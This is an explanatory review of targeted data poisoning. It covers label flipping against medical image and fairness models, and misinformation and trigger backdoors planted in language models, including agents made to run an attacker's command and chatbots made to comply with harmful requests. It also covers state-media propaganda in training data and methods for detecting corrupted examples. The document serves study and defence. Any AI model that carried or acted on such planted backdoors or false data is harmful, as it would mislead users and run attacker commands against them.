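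| Corrupted group | Share of images | No corruption | False training labels only | False training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

For the two small scanner groups, the harm stayed almost entirely inside the group, and detection rates for the other scanners changed by less than 2 points. For the random third, the harm spread evenly. With false validation labels, detection fell by about 9 points in all three random groups, including the two with correct labels.

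The Hologic result came mostly from the threshold. If the validation data mislabel a dense case as not dense, detecting it counts as a false alarm. The developer then raises the threshold to keep false alarms at 10 percent, and the model misses more real cases. When the threshold was set with correct validation labels, the same model found 89.8 percent of dense cases instead of 51.8 percent, so most of the damage could be reversed without retraining.

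Harm can also spread to other groups when the targeted group is visible. In one experiment from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, false labels for patients of one sex significantly reduced accuracy for the other sex as well. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left fewer useful examples for each.

Removing signs of the group from the data should therefore make a selective attack harder. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, tried this on lung scans that an existing model had condensed into 1,408 numbers each. A simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from these numbers with 99.4 percent accuracy, which fell to 64.7 percent after the researchers processed the numbers to remove information about sex and age.

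They then flipped up to 100 percent of the cancer labels for one sex. Without the processing, the gap between the sexes in the share of cancers found rose to nearly 1, the maximum. With it, the gap never exceeded 0.046. But the attack may have harmed both sexes equally. If the model can't tell men from women and all the men's labels are reversed, the false labels affect its predictions for everyone. Zheng and colleagues report only the gap between the sexes under attack, so the experiment shows that the harm was no longer selective, but not how much harm remained.

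### False pneumonia labels in chest X-rays

*Hidden in Plain Sight* tested attacks on individual groups using 26,684 chest X-rays. The researchers defined 17 overlapping groups: two by sex, five by age and ten by both. They attacked one group at a time, changing the labels of 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its pneumonia cases to "no finding".

Their main measure of harm was the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classifies as not having it:

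$$\text{FNR}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

$FN$ is the number of missed cases and $TP$ the number of cases found. They also defined a vulnerability score $\nu$, which describes how a group's false negative rate changes relative to the overall rate as the share of flipped labels $r$ increases. It is the slope parameter in a logistic curve,

$$f(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+\nu r)}}$$

where $a$ sets the starting level. The paper describes fitting this curve to the difference between the group's rate and the overall rate. A positive $\nu$ means the group does worse relative to the average as the attacker flips more labels.

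The researchers also tested the poisoned models on two outside datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC. The table gives each group's score when that group was the target.

| Group attacked | Original dataset | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Under 20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20 to 40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
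| 60 to 80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Boys under 20 | 3.16 | −0.06 | 1.02 |
| Girls under 20 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The harm carried over to the outside hospitals for most groups, so the models had learned something about the patients' bodies and not just a quirk of the original images. It did not carry over for patients under 20. The outside collections contain no children, and the models treated the youngest patients in those collections much like those aged 20 to 40.

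The scores are a poor guide to how many patients would be misdiagnosed. When the attack targeted women, the score was 3.91 for women and exactly −3.91 for men, and the other comparisons by sex have the same symmetry. This symmetry would arise if the fit used only whether a group was above or below the overall rate, because one sex must be above it whenever the other is below. In that case, a high score would mean that a group reliably moved from better than average to worse than average, even if the change was tiny.

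The difference between women and men is also not robust. In two other network designs, men scored higher than women, 4.31 to 3.70 in one and 5.48 to 3.46 in the other. The ranking by age was more stable. Excluding patients over 80, who were too few, those under 20 had the highest score and those aged 40 to 60 the lowest in all three designs. But the low score for the middle-aged may come partly from the measure. They make up 44 percent of the training data, so when the model misses more of their cases, the overall rate rises too.

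The striking contrast between boys and girls under 20 doesn't mean that girls were unharmed. The paper reports that the attacks reduced performance in every targeted group, and a group that was already below average could get worse without its score rising. The test set also had only 137 X-rays of girls under 20 and 278 of boys under 20, most of them probably without pneumonia.

The attacks also affected patients similar to the targets. Targeting boys under 20 also gave girls of that age a score of 2.45. Targeting the girls gave the boys a score of 1.99, far above the girls' own. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60. An attacker who wants to harm one narrow group may therefore harm similar groups as well, or instead.

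Whether small groups are more vulnerable depends on how vulnerability is measured. The researchers found no significant relationship between group size and vulnerability with the score they adopted, but with two other versions they tried, smaller groups were clearly more vulnerable (rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89).

### Are these attacks undetectable?

The subtitle of *Hidden in Plain Sight* calls the attacks undetectable, in the sense that they worsen the model's performance on one group without significantly changing its overall performance. The researchers also corrupted the validation labels, which would hide the harm from a developer who used that data to monitor training.

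But the researchers left the test labels intact and found the harm by using them to score the model on each group. A hospital could do the same if it had correctly labeled test images and records of its patients' age and sex. Calling the harm "undetectable" is therefore too strong, although it is fair when a developer has only corrupted labels or looks only at overall scores.

A change that is not statistically significant can still matter. Women make up 41 percent of the test images. If they have a similar share of the pneumonia cases, a rise of 10 percentage points in their false negative rate raises the overall rate by about 4 points, unless the rate for men falls. The researchers trained only five models per setting, so a change of that size is easy to miss.

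Large attacks also leave traces in the training data. Flipping three quarters of the women's positive labels makes pneumonia look a quarter as common in women as it is, though a developer might mistake this for a real difference between the sexes.

False labels are harder to recognise when they are only slightly wrong. An organ outline that is a little too small, for example, is less obviously a mistake than a missed pneumonia. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) simulates corrupted labels for models that outline structures in an image, such as organs, by enlarging or shrinking the outlines for a chosen share of one group's images.

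Even a clean test of each group can miss an attack on a group that the model originally served well. When the researchers flipped half the pneumonia labels of patients under 20, the group's false negative rate was still 4 points below the overall rate. When they flipped three quarters, it was 5 points above. At some fraction in between, the poisoned model would miss the same share of cases in this group as overall, so it would look fair in a comparison between groups. Finding the damage would then require comparing the group's results with its past results or with those of a model trained on clean data.

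### Attacks on fairness

An attacker may want a model to favour one group over another, instead of simply making more mistakes. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tested such an attack on datasets about credit, drug use and criminal reoffending, with gender as the group. They added examples in which people of one gender always had the positive label and people of the other always had the negative one. They measured the result partly by the statistical parity difference,

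$$\text{SPD}=\big|P(\hat y=1\mid S=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid S=0)\big|$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $S$ is the person's group. An SPD of 0 means both groups receive positive answers equally often, and an SPD of 1 means one group always does and the other never does.

When the attack added as many examples as the original dataset contained, SPD rose by 0.11 to 0.79 across four kinds of simple model and three datasets. Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, and by at least 18 points in eleven of the twelve cases, so the results don't support the paper's claim that its method preserves overall performance for an attack of this size. An attacker would also have to double the size of the dataset without anyone noticing.

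Extreme unfairness usually lowers accuracy. In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, 65.5 percent of one gender and 52.6 percent of the other have the positive label. A model that predicted positive for everyone of the first gender and negative for everyone of the second would reach the maximum SPD of 1, but would be right only 51 percent of the time.

An attack can cause milder unfairness with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Chan and Tong also tested an older method that adds mislabeled copies of randomly chosen people's records. On COMPAS, one version raised the SPD of a logistic regression model by 0.155 while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The same version made a decision tree slightly fairer, so its effect depended heavily on the kind of model.

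Attackers may also be able to increase unfairness without touching a shared dataset. In collaborative learning, several organisations train a model together while keeping their data private. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack called EAB-FL, in which a participant tampers with parts of the model that contribute little to its normal performance, making it less fair while preserving overall accuracy. Checking the training data for false labels would not reveal this kind of attack, because the attacker changes the model directly. Another attack increased the disparity between groups by 90 percent at its strongest setting, and an existing fairness method, FairFed, did not contain it.

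## What does targeted corruption do to language models?

In experiments on language models, researchers usually corrupt the data about a topic rather than a group of people. A few thousand false articles can make a model give more wrong answers about a topic without lowering its benchmark scores. The number of documents needed depends on what the model learns from them, the size of the model and the clean text around them. Propaganda and state media already appear in public training data. Chatbots can also find this material by searching the web, so a false answer does not by itself show that the training data was corrupted.

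### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small share of the tokens (words or parts of words) in The Pile, a public text collection for training language models, with false medical articles. They generated these articles with an older OpenAI model. An article might claim that an operation does not help the condition it normally treats, or play down a drug's side effects.

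The first models had 1.3 billion weights, and false articles made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the training text. Each attack targeted either general medicine, neurosurgery or medications. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on unrelated medical topics.

The researchers then tried a smaller share of misinformation. In the roughly 100 billion tokens used to train a model with 4 billion weights, they replaced one million, or 0.001 percent, with misinformation about vaccines. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's finding that harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. The 2,000 false articles cost five dollars to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7 percent of the model's answers contained incorrect information. A model trained on clean data would have made some of those mistakes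 too.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Errors on one topic barely affect a score averaged over all of medicine. The benchmarks are also multiple choice, whereas the researchers found the harm by reading what the models wrote.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes three attempts to repair poisoned models. The researchers told the models to follow the best medical evidence, gave them relevant abstracts from medical journals, and trained them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two methods might work better on a commercial chatbot.

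Checking the model's output worked better. GPT-4 broke each passage of it into simple claims, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". A program then looked for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between 21,706 medical concepts, and treated the claim as false if it found no match. This caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages, and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful.

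The check also raised many false alarms. It classified 78.1 percent of all passages correctly. Together, the three figures imply that about 71 percent of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7 percent of a model's answers were harmful and these error rates stayed the same, only about one in nine flagged answers would be harmful. The false alarms probably occur partly because the check cannot distinguish a true claim missing from the graph from a false one.

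### False capitals and the decisions built on them

Most poisoning experiments with language models use a trigger, but false documents can poison a model without one. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on text containing false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. For comparison, they trained the same models on identical text with the true capitals. They then tested whether the models would also act on the false facts.

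A direct test compared the probabilities a model gave to the true capital and the planted one when completing a sentence about the country. The planted capital had the higher probability in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The second test was a game called Guess the Capital, which never appeared in the training text.

A board in the game has eight city cards, including the true capital and the planted one. The model doesn't get to see the board as a whole. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four listed cities. Every card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and a simple program picks the card whose pattern best fits the model's answers:

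$$\hat a=\arg\min_a\, d\big(b,\,w(a)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the model's seven answers, $w(a)$ is the pattern for card $a$, and $d$ counts the places where $b$ and $w(a)$ differ. Any two patterns differ in exactly four places, so the program still picks the right card if the model makes one mistake. Because the program never changes, its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

| Model | Planted capital picked, clean model | Planted capital picked, poisoned model | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, poisoned model | Loss of accuracy |
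|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% | 22.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% | 3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% | 3.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% | 5.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 7.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% | 26.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 3.3 points |
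| Kimi-Linear-48B | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% | 5.3 points |

The models nearly always preferred the false capital in the direct test but seldom led the program to it in the game. Even so, accuracy fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points, of which only 10.3 came from extra picks of the false capital. The rest came from picks of other cities unrelated to the false statements.

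The way the game combines answers can produce such errors. Suppose the true capital is Paris and the planted one is Berlin, and four of the seven questions have different right answers for the two cities. If false training changes two of those four answers, the model's seven answers differ in two places from the right answers for Paris, for Berlin and for a third city, such as Rome. One ordinary mistake on another question can then make Rome the closest match, although the model never learned anything false about Rome.

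Measurements on the smallest model support this explanation. After false training, its accuracy fell from 68.7 to 54.7 percent on questions that separate the true capital from the planted one, and rose slightly on the others. So the damage was confined to answers that the false fact affects, even when the final choice looked unrelated. The size of the effect varied widely between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the entire drop in accuracy came from the model picking the planted capital more often.

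A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still make a bad decision. With 500 false statements per fact, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5B model switched from the true capital to the planted one, and for 12 of 18 with the 1.5B model. In those cases, false training had brought the two capitals close to a tie, with the true one still ahead. Later training on the true capitals restored the direct answers but not the decisions.

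A general benchmark would reveal little of this. In a separate run, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals and then tested it on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam. It scored 4.39 points lower than before the training. But training on true capitals lowered the score almost as much, and the remaining difference of 0.31 points could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from the model forgetting other things during the extra training, whether the text was true or false.

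Real misinformation often combines a false number with a misleading story, and a model trained on it can learn one without the other. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The actual figure was 183 people facing legal action, of whom police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

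In 15 of 36 answers, the model claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The count varied widely between the three training runs (5, 2 and 8 out of 12), so the rate is imprecise. Models often repeated the story without the false number, 183, so a fact-checker who looked only for that number would miss these answers. Models also learned the story from posts that gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests.

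### Does the number or the share of documents matter?

Alber and colleagues assumed that an attacker needs more articles when a model has more training data. TechSpot quotes their estimate of 40,000 articles for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Both numbers are twenty times those in their own experiment, which used 2,000 articles.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* challenged this assumption in October 2025. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, as developers often do, so larger models were trained on more text. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. In every model, 250 of these documents were enough to create a backdoor, so that the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100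 documents.

The 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The researchers also trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of text and got similar results. In two other tests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in the other, a trigger made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

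The two-weight model from the experiments on rare cues in images may explain why the share mattered so little. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so clean documents do not push its weight down. Misinformation about vaccines is different, because true articles about vaccines contradict it. If a collection contains 2,000 false articles and 20,000 true ones on the same subject, the false ones are 9 percent of the articles on that subject. In a collection twenty times as large, with the same 2,000 false articles, they would be only 0.5 percent. The figure of 250 may therefore apply to backdoors but not to false claims about well-covered topics.

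Model size can also matter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent issue an attacker's command when the trigger appeared in its input.

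The table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was ordinary text that could appear in a folder name.

| Weights | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Every model received the same number and the same share of poisoned tokens, so the experiment isolates the effect of model size but cannot show whether the number or the share matters. The earlier experiments did not isolate size, because their larger models also had more clean text, which could have offset a greater susceptibility to poisoning. But changing the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size had made little difference to the gibberish backdoor, so size probably had little effect on it too.

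A better explanation may be that the two backdoors were tested at different points in training. The researchers measured the gibberish backdoor directly after the first stage, whereas the agents' backdoor had to persist through three further stages on clean data. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through this later training.

The smallest amounts of poison in the two experiments were similar. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest agent still issued the command on some prompts. The 250 documents in the other experiment contained about 420,000 tokens. Neither experiment tested models with more than 13 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for the largest current models.

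### How clean examples can strengthen a cue

Adding clean data normally weakens poisoning or leaves it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can also make a model learn a cue it would otherwise have missed.

Their simplest example uses handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled all of them "7". The training data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without a patch. When the researchers added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. When they repeated the training with 9,000 more images of 0 to 4, all correctly labeled and without a patch, that share rose to 60.5 percent.

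The network could fit every image in the first dataset by learning either that the patch means "7" or that the digits 0 to 4 do. The second rule has no effect on a 5 or an 8. The extra clean images contradict that rule, so only the patch explains the false labels.

The researchers saw a similar effect in language models. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered 72 percent of questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it mentioned another name.

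| Poisoned examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 patched and mislabeled digits | Calls other digits "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| 5,000 number lists for "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 obsolete bird names for "Michael" | Writes like a person of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, the model gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced German in at most 4 percent of answers. When they fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest with 30 percent poisoned and disappeared when all or none of them were.

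They explain this with a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. A small version of it fits in one line:

$$\min_{a,b}\ \sum_i\big(y_i-s\,a-b\,z_i\big)^2+\lambda\,(a^2+b^2)$$

For each example $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the example comes from the German-speaking model and 0 if it is clean, and $z_i$ is 1 if the example contains the trigger. The weight $a$ is on the task (continuing a list of numbers), which every example shares, and the weight $b$ is on the trigger. The number $s$ is the strength of the task's signal relative to the trigger's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

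Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $s$ is 3, because the whole prompt is about numbers and only one word is the trigger. With ten poisoned examples and no clean ones, the penalty causes the best fit to put most of the weight on the task, and $b$ is only 0.10. Adding ten clean examples raises $b$ to 0.83, and adding a hundred raises it to 0.90. An ordinary question has nothing to do with lists of numbers, so only $b$ affects its answer.

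This is consistent with the finding that counterexamples weaken a false link. Unlike counterexamples, the clean lists do not contain the cue, which is the name Michael. They are evidence against the competing explanation, which makes the name more informative.

The clean data had the strongest effect when it closely matched the poisoned data in task and format. Unrelated instructions did not produce the effect and weakened it when the researchers mixed them in. Clean data was not always needed. In one run, a different model, Gemma-3-4b, gave German answers 74 percent of the time after training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

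Like number lists, text can look harmless and still influence the model trained on it. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that such text, when written by a biased model, can pass on a social bias while leaving the new model's general abilities largely intact.

### State media and propaganda in training data

Researchers can't usually inspect the training data of commercial models, so they look for propaganda in public collections of web text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of one such collection, CulturaX, for passages that match media coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

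To test whether such text changes a model, they then trained Llama-2-13b on these documents. After training on as few as 6,400 of them, it answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

The evidence about commercial models is less direct. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed it correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as phrases from general web text. This suggests that their training data included such material. In a blind test, nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3 percent of cases. Across 37 countries, models also gave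 answers more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is only a correlation. People in those countries may write more favourably about their governments for other reasons, such as fear of punishment.

State media can make up a large share of the available text in small languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched another public collection, FineWeb, and its multilingual companion for pages from state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These made up 17.8 percent of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, compared with 1.0 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese. Somewhat more than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages came from outlets whose content a government controls.

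State media's share of English pages fell from 0.36 percent in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39 to 93 percent. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, which slightly exaggerates the change. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. Controlled outlets' share can therefore rise without anyone planting text, if reliable sources withdraw.

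Some publishers do seem to be writing for language models, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, along with signs that models had absorbed them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how its developers removed Russian state propaganda from their data before training a model for European languages.

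In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement of AI opponents who want to spoil future training data with misleading material so that models become less useful. Making a model worse at everything is an availability attack, not a targeted one.

### False answers from search results

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat propaganda that was never in their training data. A developer can block a website from search results immediately, but removing what a model has already learned from it may require new training.

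Early reports did not always separate the two routes. *TildeOpen LLM* cites a 2025 test by the company NewsGuard, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found little evidence of grooming in a small study. They attribute most references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are topics that good sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only unreliable pages. Alyukov and colleagues note that grooming requires someone to plant material for later training, whereas a data void can lead to a false answer without any such plan.

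A larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), also points to search. It collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The rates did not rise before the election. They may include answers that cite a source in order to refute it.

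Models gave much worse answers on topics chosen because reliable coverage was scarce. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on 128 questions each. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its answers, and Mistral did so in 71 percent. Most questions people ask have better sources, so these figures do not describe ordinary use.

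Li and colleagues tested the search route under controlled conditions by giving models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes. The models' answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. The researchers changed only the retrieved text, so a clean training set would not have prevented the shift.

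## Can the corrupted examples be found in the training data?

Software can find many false labels if they are scattered at random, because each one conflicts with correctly labeled examples that resemble it. Targeted corruption weakens this conflict. If most labels in a small group are false, a program that deletes exceptions may delete the true ones. Every detection method assumes something about how corrupted data differ from clean data, and both attacks and accidents can violate that assumption. Trusted labels for the affected group avoid much of this difficulty, but a developer has to know which group needs them.

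### Removing examples with a high loss

TRIM, a defence designed for linear regression, assumes that a model fits corrupted examples worse than clean ones. The developer chooses a number $m$ of examples to remove from the $n$ in the dataset. TRIM trains a model on the whole dataset, computes the loss on each example and keeps the $n-m$ examples with the lowest loss. It then trains a new model on those, recomputes the loss on the whole dataset and selects again, repeating until the selection stops changing.

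SEVER works similarly but uses gradients. An example's gradient describes how its loss responds to small changes in the model's weights, and therefore how training on the example would change those weights. SEVER finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the examples whose gradients lie farthest along it.

Both methods can fail when false labels outnumber true ones in a group. Jagielski and colleagues built an artificial dataset of three groups with 20 examples each, and added 30 mislabeled examples to one group. A logistic regression model trained on this data favoured the false label for that group. TRIM then removed the genuine examples because they had a higher loss than the mislabeled ones, and this made the model worse. For example, a model that gives the false label a probability of 60 percent has a loss of 0.51 on each falsely labeled example and 0.92 on each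 correctly labeled one.

The researchers also tested both defences on the face photographs. They set $m$ to the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer would not know. The table gives the target damage for four of the worst-hit groups when the attacker added two mislabeled examples for every genuine one.

| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 points | −2 points | 17 points |
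| 2 | 31 points | 6 points | 17 points |
| 3 | 29 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| 4 | 24 points | 26 points | 18 points |

TRIM eliminated the damage to one group but slightly increased the damage to another. With a quarter as many mislabeled examples, the damage to one group stayed at 12 points with TRIM and rose to 13 with SEVER. On the film reviews, TRIM did not help the version of BERT with only its last part trained, and it reduced the damage to the fully trained version by only about 8 percent.

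Looking for examples with high loss also works poorly when the corruption leaves the labels correct. The marked zeros in Yang and colleagues' experiments were correctly labeled, so a network could easily fit them.

### Following each example through training

A large network eventually memorises most false labels, so its loss on them may be low by the end of training. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, therefore measure how well the network fits each example throughout training. After each epoch $t$, they compute the margin, which is the network's score for the recorded label $y$ minus its highest score for any other label. They then average it over $T$ epochs:

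$$\text{AUM}(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x)-\max_{i\neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

Here $z_i^{(t)}(x)$ is the score for label $i$. If a picture of a bird is labeled "dog", training on that picture raises its score for "dog", while training on correctly labeled birds raises its score for "bird". The margin therefore stays low or negative for much of training.

To decide how low an image's average margin must be to count as suspicious, the researchers move some randomly chosen images into an invented extra class, so that their labels are all wrong. They stop training before the network can memorise these wrong labels, then remove any other image whose average margin is no higher than the 99th percentile of the moved images' average margins. They repeat the process with a different selection so that they can check the images they moved the first time.

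Removing suspicious examples works well when errors are spread evenly over the data. When 20 percent of CIFAR-10's labels were replaced at random, removing the suspicious images lowered the test error from 25.0 to 9.8 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for a network trained only on the correctly labeled images. Detection was harder when errors were few and the dataset had 100 or 200 classes.

The method needs correctly labeled examples that resemble the mislabeled ones. If most of the puffins in a dataset had the label "dog", training on one of them would raise the score for "dog" on the others. The mislabeled puffins could then have margins as high as those of correctly labeled images, and the few puffins labeled "bird" would look mislabeled.

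A newer method makes a similar assumption. In *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) add copies of some images with randomly changed labels. After each training epoch, they record whether the network favours each image's given label. A second network sorts these records into two clusters, and images grouped with the deliberately mislabeled copies count as errors. Their analysis assumes that within each class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. A class of 5,000 images can meet this condition even if every label in a group of 100 is wrong.

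### Influence scores

Another approach uses each example's self-influence, which is how much the loss on that example would rise if the developer retrained the model without it. Self-influence should be high for an isolated false label, because no other example supports that label.

Suppose a model gives every member of a group the same probabilities, equal to each label's share of the group's training data. The table shows what happens when one example is left out of a group of 100.

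| False labels in the group | Self-influence of a false label | Self-influence of a true label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.0025 |
| 60 | 0.0068 | 0.015 |

When there are only two false labels, they score much higher than the true labels. With 20, the gap is much smaller but still clear. With 60, the false labels reinforce one another, and the true labels score higher.

Retraining a neural network once for every example would take far too long. A method called TracIn approximates self-influence from a single training run:

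$$\text{SI}(z)=\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\big\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\big\rVert^2$$

The sum covers the steps $t$ at which the network trained on example $z$. Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $|B_t|$ is the number of examples processed together, and $\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\rVert$ is the length of the example's gradient at the network's weights $\theta_t$. An example gets a high score if training on it keeps changing the weights a lot.

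*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compares four influence scores on three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was the best at finding false labels spread evenly over the classes. It became less accurate as the share of false labels fell, and much less accurate when they were all in one class, especially for models trained from scratch. Targeted corruption typically involves few false labels and confines them to one class. Restricting the errors to one class in the experiment also reduced their number, so the results do not show how much each change contributed to the loss of accuracy.

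None of the four scores could find images damaged by stripes or altered brightness. One of them had the further weakness of adding up an example's influence on all the validation data, so an example that helped some people and harmed others could get a total near zero.

### Clustering internal representations

Other methods examine a trained network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from each input. They depend on corrupted examples having different representations from clean ones with the same label. Activation clustering usually divides each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious.

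Spectral signatures looks for a direction instead. Let $r_i$ be the representation of example $i$, $\bar r$ the average for its class, and $v$ the direction in which the class varies most. Each example's score is

$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

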